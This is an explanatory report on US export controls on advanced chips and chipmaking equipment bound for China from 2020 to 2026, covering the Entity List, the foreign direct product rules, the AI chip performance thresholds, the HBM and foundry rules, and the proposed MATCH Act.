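1. *Which technology or equipment?* The chip meets this part of the test if it is the direct product of certain US software or technology for electronics, computing or telecommunications. It also does so if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of such US software or technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can be enough. The machine need not come from the United States, as long as someone built it with the right American technology.
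2. *Which product?* For Huawei, any product counts. There is no performance threshold, and an unfinished wafer (the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips) is covered as much as a finished chip.
3. *Which buyer?* TSMC must have "knowledge" that Huawei is a party to the transaction, or that the chip will go into a part or device that Huawei makes, buys or orders. Selling to the assembly factory instead of Huawei therefore changes nothing, provided that TSMC knows where the phones are going.

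The processor meets all three conditions, so TSMC needs a US license to ship it from Taiwan to China, even though it has never entered the United States. BIS says in its guidance, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, that it presumes denial but reviews case by case any items that can support only telecommunications below the 5G level. If TSMC sells a wafer to another company for finishing and knows that Huawei is the customer for the final chip, that sale also needs a license, which either company may apply for.

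The direct product rule sets no minimum percentage of US content. It can cover a chip that contains none, and whether it does can depend on the buyer, which makes the rule very powerful against a single company. Its power also depends on the fact that no advanced chip factory could at that time operate without American equipment. The rule would not cover chips from a factory that replaced all of that equipment and the relevant American software.

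BIS has since applied the method to other groups, marking each company's entry on the Entity List with a numbered footnote. BIS's text of August 2026 contains these versions:

| Footnote | Companies | Foreign-made goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Any direct product of certain US electronics, computing or telecommunications technology, software or equipment |
| 3 | Russian and Belarusian military end users and their suppliers | Any direct product of technology or software on the control list, in any field |
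| 4 | Chinese organizations in fields such as supercomputing | As for footnote 1, with some encryption technology added |
| 5 | Companies linked to advanced chipmaking | Certain chipmaking equipment |

SMIC's December 2020 listing had no footnote. It restricted what SMIC could buy from the United States but did not cover most foreign-made machines, which BIS addressed later. A separate direct product rule covers AI chips whether or not the buyer is on any list.

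### The subsidiary problem

Another weakness of listings is how they treat corporate families. Until September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" test. A listed company's restrictions covered its branches, even those operating under another name, because they were legally the same company. A separately incorporated subsidiary was restricted only if BIS listed it too. The Huawei notice therefore had to name 68 affiliates, and BIS kept publishing rules to add more.

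BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced that test with an ownership rule, known as the Affiliates Rule. A foreign company automatically comes under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 percent of it. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for sanctions, and also applied it to the Military End-User List and some sanctioned companies.

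Stakes add up. Suppose one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip distributor, another owns 25 percent, and investors with no connection to either own the rest. Neither listed company has a majority, but together they hold

30% + 25% = 55%,

so the rule catches the distributor. BIS's own example uses stakes of 35 and 15 percent, which come to exactly 50 and are also enough. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to the whole company, even when it comes from the smaller shareholder.

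The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If the distributor owns half of a warehouse company, the warehouse company is restricted too, because BIS counts the distributor's whole stake once the distributor is itself restricted. BIS does not multiply the stakes, which would give the two listed companies a combined interest of only 27.5 percent in the warehouse company (55 percent of 50 percent). If the listed companies had owned 49 percent of the distributor, neither the distributor nor the warehouse company would have come under the rule.

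BIS treats a listed company's large minority stake in a buyer, even 49 percent, or shared board members as a "red flag" that calls for more checking. A seller who cannot determine how much of a buyer listed companies own must resolve the doubt, get a license or find an exception before shipping. Liability under the Affiliates Rule is strict, so a seller who reasonably but wrongly believed that a buyer was independent could still face a penalty. This standard is much harsher than the knowledge standard in the direct product rule.

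The change also meant that exporters could no longer just search for a buyer's name on a government list, because no public list would contain all the restricted companies. BIS pointed out that many firms already checked ownership for Treasury sanctions. It expected the change to add only about 245 license applications a year, less than 1 percent of the number it handled in 2019. That estimate probably leaves out most of the cost, because a seller who expects a denial, or cannot find out who owns the buyer, will often drop the sale without applying.

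### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. Less than two weeks later, China announced its broadest controls so far on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the new controls reached products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules reach chips made abroad with American technology.

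After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, China paused the October controls for a year. In exchange, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10, 2025, and scheduled its return for November 10, 2026. The notice does not mention China or rare earths, and describes the year only as time for BIS to continue evaluating US interests.

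Days before the rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce, and China's response fits that reading. On November 9, China extended its own pause on the October rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended relief for 16 American organizations on its export control list by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Two weeks later it extended, to January 27, the suspension of its near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures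 on dual-use items export* (2026).

In early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule was therefore still suspended and the "legally distinct" test still applied. Under that test, a subsidiary of a listed company can buy without an Entity List license unless BIS has listed it too, although other controls, such as those on AI chips, may stop the sale.

### How well listing by name works

Listing lets BIS restrict one company without burdening trade with the rest of its country. BIS can also act in a day, because it does not have to define a dangerous technology, a task that delayed the emerging-technology process under ECRA for years.

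Huawei's listing took effect at once, but only for goods already subject to the EAR. BIS took 12 months from the listing to reach the chips from Taiwan and 15 to reach chips that other companies had designed, and Huawei used the time to build up stocks. The committee is also often criticized as slow, because it has to gather facts on each company and approve the listing by vote. BIS can act faster with an is-informed letter, but sellers that don't receive the letter remain free to supply the buyer, and the government still has to notice the buyer first.

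Shell companies are a harder problem because registering a new company takes days and, under the "legally distinct" test, existing listings do not cover it. BIS can notify sellers that a buyer is acting as a front for a listed company, and since 2024 it has been able to list an address, so that every company using that address needs a license. The Affiliates Rule would do more, because it would cover a new subsidiary from the day of its registration. But it would not cover a company whose shares are in the name of a cooperative individual, or one in which listed companies hold 49 percent and exercise control by other means. The rule works best against corporate groups with honest ownership records, which smugglers are unlikely to keep.

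Critics also object to using listings as leverage in negotiations. In September 2025 BIS wrote that the old test was "not sufficient to adequately protect" US national security or foreign policy interests, but it returned to that test six weeks later. Companies that had paid for new ownership checks did not know whether they would need them. Defenders reply that ECRA allows controls for foreign policy as well as security, and that a control is useful if it can be traded for something valuable. Rare-earth magnets are valuable to American industry and the armed forces.

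The trade looks less impressive given that China imposed the October controls after the Affiliates Rule, so lifting both mostly restored the position of early September 2025. Global Rift reports that China's April 2025 licensing requirement for seven other rare earths, including two critical for high-performance magnets, stayed in force throughout. The United States gained relief from a new threat, and both countries kept the option of bringing their measures back.

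None of these fixes would work against a buyer whom BIS has no reason to suspect. This is a serious limit for AI chips, because a Chinese cloud company with a clean record can train a model for the army as easily as a listed one. In October 2022, BIS therefore began to control the most capable chips regardless of who in China was buying them.

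## Performance thresholds for AI chips, 2022 to 2024

BIS first restricted Nvidia's AI chips by letter. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company it needed a license to send its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia, according to a securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Six weeks later, BIS applied a similar two-part test to every seller.

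### From named buyers to a class of chip

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created ECCN 3A090 for the most capable chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Sending either to any buyer in China required a license, and BIS would presume that applications should be denied. A server with even one controlled chip fell under the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, senior officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift in export controls on China.

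Most of BIS's stated reasons were military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and decisions, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to refine the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI tools for monitoring and tracking Chinese citizens.

BIS extended the control beyond military buyers because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion," under which the state works to remove barriers between civilian industry and the defense sector.

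One commenter objected that China's weapons mostly run on older chips, which China makes itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that this might be true of some weapons, but that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used in weapons design. That is a better argument for controlling supercomputers than for controlling every AI chip sold to a civilian company. The case for the wider control depends on the argument about military-civil fusion, and on how readily computing passes from Chinese companies to the army.

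The controls also had the broader aim of gaining "as large a lead as possible," in the words of Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. He had said that the United States would no longer follow a "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead. BIS later described his remarks as a preview of the policy.

BIS relied on ECRA's general powers rather than section 4817, the provision for emerging technologies, because it considered the matter too urgent for advance notice and comment. BIS expected the new chip entries to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

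Because TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for China-bound chips that met the 3A090 test. The rule applied to any buyer, unlike the Huawei rule. A Chinese company that had used certain American software to design a chip above the threshold also needed a license to send the design to a factory abroad.

### The 2022 test and the chips that avoided it

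A chip fell under 3A090 in 2022 only if it met two conditions:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting its connections to working memory.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. Multiplying by it makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. The A100 performs about 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold. Its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

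The rule included the second condition because companies train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. A fast chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting for data from the others.

The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that missed one of them. Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800, that kept the AI computing speed of the originals but had a lower transfer rate. The Congressional Research Service reports that the rate was 400 gigabytes per second for both. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

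Slower links hurt training less than the test assumed. Engineers can reduce how much data the chips exchange, or schedule the exchanges while the chips are busy computing. By 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October of that year it rewrote 3A090 without the transfer-rate condition, effective November 17. (In its replies to commenters BIS still wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the new entry does not contain it.)

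### The formulas of October 2023

The new entry uses two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The computation in AI models consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform per second. The formula doubles this number because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. The exporter can therefore usually take the operations per second from the data sheet and multiply by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

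The revised formula gives the same numbers as the 2022 formula, but it addresses an industry complaint that the old rule never defined an "operation." The exporter must also use the rate for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them.

The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

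The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The area, in square millimeters, includes only logic dies made by a process that uses modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap, older silicon.

BIS introduced performance density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 6. If the designer splits it into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600, which is below the 4,800 threshold. But each also has a third of the area, so its density is still 6, which exceeds the limit of 5.92 that BIS set for such chips.

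| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Data-center chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | License needed; denial presumed |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License needed; denial presumed |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may insist on a license |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may insist on a license |

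The advance notice in the last two rows is part of a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller tells BIS about a planned sale, and BIS and the other agencies have 25 days to decide whether the seller may use the exception. Sellers may not use it for military buyers or to get around the Entity List. The exception lets the government review sales of mid-range chips without requiring a full application for each one.

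Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, they need a license, but exporters can use the notice procedure. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new thresholds covered its RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, along with the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S. Systems containing any of these chips also needed licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023).

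A contract factory may not know how fast a customer's chip will be, so BIS gave factories a rough substitute for TPP. If a company headquartered in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory should assume the chip is probably controlled unless it can establish otherwise.

### The H100 and the H20

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

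1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

more than three times the 4,800 limit. Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia announced three new chips for China. The most important was the H20, a modified H100 with fewer active cores. Its commonly cited rate is about 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

296 × 8 = 2,368.

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, where the first test in 3A090.b begins. The second test begins at a TPP of only 1,600, so the H20 also had to keep its density below 3.2, which required at least 740 square millimeters of silicon. If the H20 uses the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimeters, with part of it switched off, its density is about 2.9. Switching off part of a large die lowers the chip's density, but makes the chip expensive to produce for its performance.

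| Chip | Approximate TPP | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | Free, because of slower links | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free, because of slower links | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not yet announced | Free |

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic throughput of one H100, plus the power and networking to run them.

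Running a finished model, known as inference, is different. When a language model writes a reply to one user, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory for each new word or piece of a word, but does only about two operations with each weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, on a chip that can read 3.5 trillion bytes per second. Reading the weights takes

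70 billion ÷ 3.5 trillion = 0.02 seconds,

or 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic comes to about 140 billion operations, which an H20 could do in half a millisecond at its peak rate and an H100 in less than a tenth of a millisecond. With the same memory, the H100 would hardly be faster. Providers can handle many users' requests with each reading of the weights, and computing speed then matters more, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

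Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. Nvidia could therefore reduce the H20's arithmetic speed and still give it very fast memory. The Congressional Research Service describes the chip as optimized for inference and memory bandwidth. Because BIS had removed the transfer-rate condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 fast links to other chips. BIS did not require licenses for the H20 until 2025.

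The 2023 thresholds coincided with a fall in Nvidia's business in China. In February 2024 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that China accounted for a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-center revenue. The share had earlier been as high as a quarter (Fortune, 2024). The fall in share overstates the fall in sales, because total data-center revenue grew by 217 percent that fiscal year. But sales to China also declined significantly in the fourth quarter because of the licensing requirements, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*.

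### Supercomputers, people and subsidiaries

A buyer can get around a limit on each chip by combining many weaker ones. The October 2022 rule partly addressed this through an end-use control on supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. Four thousand chips that each perform 50 trillion 32-bit operations per second would reach the 32-bit threshold. A seller who knows that chips or certain other parts are going into such a machine needs a license and cannot use a license exception, even if the chips are too slow for 3A090 to cover them.

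The supercomputer control depends heavily on what the seller knows. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS expected five license applications a year under this control, compared with 1,600 for the chips. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

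The same rule restricted Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China. In 2023 BIS clarified that the restriction applied to people who authorize shipments, deliver goods or service machines, but not to those who do administrative or clerical work. A commenter predicted that some engineers would give up US nationality to keep their jobs in China. BIS warned anyone considering this not to assume that they could come back.

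By 2023 BIS had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. It responded by requiring a license for controlled chips going to any company that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was.

BIS extended the license requirement for the chips themselves from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that are also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. The added countries include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Israel, according to Nvidia's filing. Most buyers in the added countries could expect approval, since BIS was mainly trying to prevent them from passing chips on to China. Chinese-owned buyers there faced a presumption of denial.

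These changes did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. A commenter had raised this problem after the first rule, and BIS replied that it was concerned too and asked for suggestions. Three years later, it issued a rule on renting chips abroad.

### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

A published performance threshold is easy to apply. An engineer can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before it goes on sale, competitors face the same limit, and a company does not need to guess what officials will think. Vague wording removes much of this advantage. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and BIS rewrote the control list entry partly in response.

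A published threshold also lets designers build chips that fall just below it. Nvidia did so twice, and the Congressional Research Service reports that AMD also made such chips for China. Nvidia's A800 and H800 had reduced link speed but full AI computing speed, while its later H20 had about 85 percent less computing speed than the H100. Such chips seriously weaken the controls when the threshold limits something buyers can easily do without, but they may be roughly what the government intended to allow when it limits something buyers need. The 2023 thresholds did fairly well at limiting what buyers need for training, but poorly for inference.

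If the limit stays at 4,800 while the best American chips improve, the gap between what American and Chinese buyers can get keeps growing, as Sullivan's policy intended. But more ordinary products will also exceed the limit, as the RTX 4090 already did in 2023. BIS exempted slower chips not made for data centers so that the new thresholds would not cover more and more of them over time. If Chinese companies learn to mass-produce equally good chips, the control will cost American firms sales without denying China much.

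One alternative is to tie the limit to the best chip on the market. In 2023, with the H100 as the standard, a limit of 15 percent of the best chip's TPP would have been about 2,375, just high enough to allow the H20. Once a chip twice as fast came out, China could buy chips twice as fast as the H20. Chipmakers would keep a market in China and the American lead would stay proportionally the same, but Chinese buyers would get more computing power every year.

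Whether a fixed limit is acceptable depends on the danger it is meant to address. The computing power needed to simulate a nuclear explosion does not increase when American chips get faster, so a fixed limit suits that threat better. If the worry is that China's army will overtake America's in AI, the ratio between the two countries' computing power matters more. BIS gave both reasons and never ranked them, which makes it hard to judge where the limit should be.

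BIS set fixed thresholds and promised to review them regularly. It took a year to close the gap that let Chinese companies buy the A800 and H800. It can act faster against a single company by sending a letter, and in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia it also set a limit relative to a named product. The notice procedure was a useful compromise because it let BIS examine chips in the middle range before they shipped. The H20, however, was slow enough that the procedure did not apply to it.

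The experience of 2022 and 2023 suggests that choosing the right properties to measure matters more than making the limit adjust automatically. A sliding limit on computing speed would have failed to account for the H20's memory, as the fixed limit did. Limits on individual chips, whether fixed or sliding, also do not restrict how many chips a buyer may have, so BIS's 2026 rule on renting chips also uses TPP to limit whole data centers.

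These thresholds apply to chips that depend on American technology. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might help Chinese suppliers replace American ones, and wrote that it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself. To keep China from making its own AI chips, BIS also had to control chipmaking equipment, which it did in the same October 2022 rule.

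## Controls on chipmaking tools, memory and contract chipmakers, 2022 to 2026

A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could have equally good chips made to their own designs. They can try to have them made in a Chinese factory, which needs foreign machines, or by a contract factory abroad, usually TSMC. Most AI processors also need a special kind of fast memory, and in 2022 nearly all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron. Since 2022 BIS has restricted the machines, the memory and the contract factories.

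### What a chip factory needs

A factory builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on the film with light (*lithography*) and etches away the unneeded parts. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching.

Lithography sets the basic limit on how small the features can be. The finest pattern of parallel lines that a machine can print in one exposure has a half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next, of

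half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine 193-nanometer light through a film of water, are called immersion machines. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light. Their limits are about

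- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometers;
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10 nanometers.

Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. But a factory can get below 36 nanometers without EUV through *multi-patterning*, which means splitting one pattern over several exposures, or depositing and etching extra material along the edges of each printed line. SMIC has made chips of the 7-nanometer generation this way. Multi-patterning adds cost and defects, and it makes a factory more dependent on good deposition and etching tools. Each exposure must also line up with the last to within a few nanometers, so regulators classify DUV machines partly by this alignment error, called *overlay*.

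Chinese toolmakers need foreign parts too, such as lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer still. Machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a ban on servicing them might eventually stop them working, even though a ban on new sales would not affect them.

### The American tool rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule put certain advanced deposition tools on the control list for China. Its end-use control went much further. A seller needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew the item was for a Chinese plant making any of these:

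- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometer generation or better;
- DRAM, the main working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash storage with at least 128 layers.

The rule also covered parts for making chipmaking tools in China. Together with the restriction on US persons, it forced American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from the advanced plants.

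The control applied to the plant, not the company, so a chipmaker could keep buying American machines for a building that made older chips. Many tools work equally well on old and new production lines, so BIS relied on sellers to know what each building produced and on buyers not to move the machines.

The controls were looser for foreign companies' plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory there, could import American tools without individual licenses as "validated end users." According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS removed their Chinese plants from that program, effective at the end of 2025. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, had the same status until December 2024.

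In October 2023 BIS added tools to the list and extended the controls to other countries under US arms embargoes. It also began requiring a US license for some of ASML's older immersion machines, those with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometers, if they contained any controlled American part and were bound for an advanced Chinese plant. The requirement did not apply if the government of the exporting country already controlled the machine.

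### Where Dutch and Japanese rules are looser

The United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, and both agreed in early 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less, and for some deposition tools. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing of the two older ASML models that BIS had brought under US controls in 2023, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

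These lists overlap heavily with the American one. The main difference is that the American end-use control applies to everything a seller knows is going to an advanced Chinese plant, while the Dutch and Japanese controls mostly apply to listed machines. Applied Materials needs a license to sell such a plant an unlisted etching tool, but a Japanese competitor often does not. The same goes for components and servicing. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the Entity List covering China's main chipmakers.

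Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former National Security Council official, told a House subcommittee that advanced Chinese plants still obtain essential tools, parts and servicing from American allies (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). He argued that this access helps those plants keep their existing machines running and shifts business away from American firms.

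Older immersion machines are the other large gap, which American rules also have. A Chinese company can buy one for a plant that makes ordinary chips, with a Dutch license where one is needed. The company can then use the machine for multi-patterning if it moves the machine or upgrades the plant.

### The December 2024 rules on tools and memory

In December 2024 BIS tried to close some of these gaps itself. It added controls on tools used for multi-patterning and advanced packaging, and on some "node-agnostic" tools used on both old and new production lines. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also put 140 Chinese organizations on the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, with a stricter version for 16 of the listed companies.

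The new rule could cover nearly any machine in the world, because almost every modern machine contains chips and almost every chip comes from a factory that uses American tools. BIS exempted equipment from some 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that they would run their own controls. South Korea got no exemption. BIS already has a legal method for closing the remaining gap between American and allied controls, so leaving it open is largely a diplomatic choice.

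The same package restricted *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed right beside the processor, which can then read data much faster than from ordinary memory. The chip thresholds of 2023 had ignored memory speed, often the bottleneck in running language models. BIS now controls HBM by

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack,

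and requires a license for China above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of the HBM3 generation delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, or 6.8 per square millimeter. The threshold was low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production.

The memory control does not apply once a manufacturer has mounted the HBM on a processor. BIS then treats the two as one chip and controls it based on its computing speed, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 until BIS restricted that chip separately in 2025. Losing access to HBM was more serious for Chinese designers. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts consider HBM a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and that Chinese officials pressed the United States in 2025 to relax the control.

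ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading hope for making its own HBM. It reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell outside the 2022 limit for DRAM, much as Nvidia had redesigned chips to stay below a threshold. In December 2024, BIS replaced that limit with tests based on the size and density of the memory cells. It did not put CXMT on the Entity List, and in September 2025 the company could still buy American tools for work outside the controls.

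### Contract factories abroad

In late 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but a Chinese design company had ordered the dies. BIS's 2023 guidance for factories was easy to get around because it covered only large chips with HBM. A customer could order a bare die and have another company add the memory later.

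The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 put the burden of proof on the *foundry*, the industry's name for a contract factory. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled AI chip for data centers. As BIS issued it, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. *A trusted designer.* BIS published a list of "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Designers from Taiwan and many partner countries could also count as "authorized" for a limited time, if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information about themselves.
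2. *Packaging by the foundry.* The foundry could package the die itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. *A trusted packager.* An approved packaging company could confirm the same thing. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry does not have to count the transistors. It multiplies the area of the die by the typical density of the manufacturing process. A process of the 7-nanometer generation fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a 400-square-millimeter die has an estimated

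400 × 90 million = 36 billion,

which is over the limit. A phone processor of 100 square millimeters comes to 9 billion and passes easily. The method is crude, but a foundry can apply it without believing anything the customer says about the chip's speed or purpose. Most Chinese designers of phone and car chips could still use TSMC, as long as they accepted a packager that BIS trusted.

BIS tightened the rule in November 2026 as part of its rule on renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Which ways they have lost depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Approved and authorized designers keep their own route. For other designers, a transistor count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption.

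### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties thought the tool controls were still too weak. In February 2026, the chairs of two House committees asked the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on all equipment and components that China cannot make itself. They also asked for limits on servicing machines already in Chinese plants, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

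Two months later, legislators in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to adopt matching controls. Officials would list the "chokepoint" tools and the Chinese plants that warrant controls, then negotiate with allies. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to that country's machines. The bill covers any machine that contains any controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology. Commerce could lift the controls on a country that later adopted matching rules.

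The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), prepared for the committee stage in April, softened the bill by giving allies more time and replacing a flat policy of denial with a presumption of denial. The sponsor kept both changes in June when he proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

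| | April 2026 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| License review | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Tools covered at a minimum | All tools already needing a license; all immersion DUV machines; certain deposition and etching tools | Tools under ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002; some older lithography machines under 3B993 |
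| Chinese companies covered | Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, all Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and research partners | Advanced chip plants, Chinese toolmakers, and those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC already under US end-user or end-use controls |

Both versions spare existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, such as Samsung's, and both would expire after five years.

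Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said that it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the defense bill text that a senior House Republican released on December 8 included a version of it, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. McGuire told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The House could vote on the defense bill within days, but as of December 9, 2026, the measure was not law.

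### Leverage and its costs

McGuire's case for such measures starts from how hard the tools are to copy. In his 2025 testimony he called controls on them the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has over China in technology, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines. He thought the existing controls had slowed China, but that listing companies one by one could not keep up with how fast it builds or with its complicated corporate structures. He therefore wanted country-wide controls on every tool capable of advanced production, and wanted allies to lose their exemption from the foreign direct product rule until their controls fully matched American ones.

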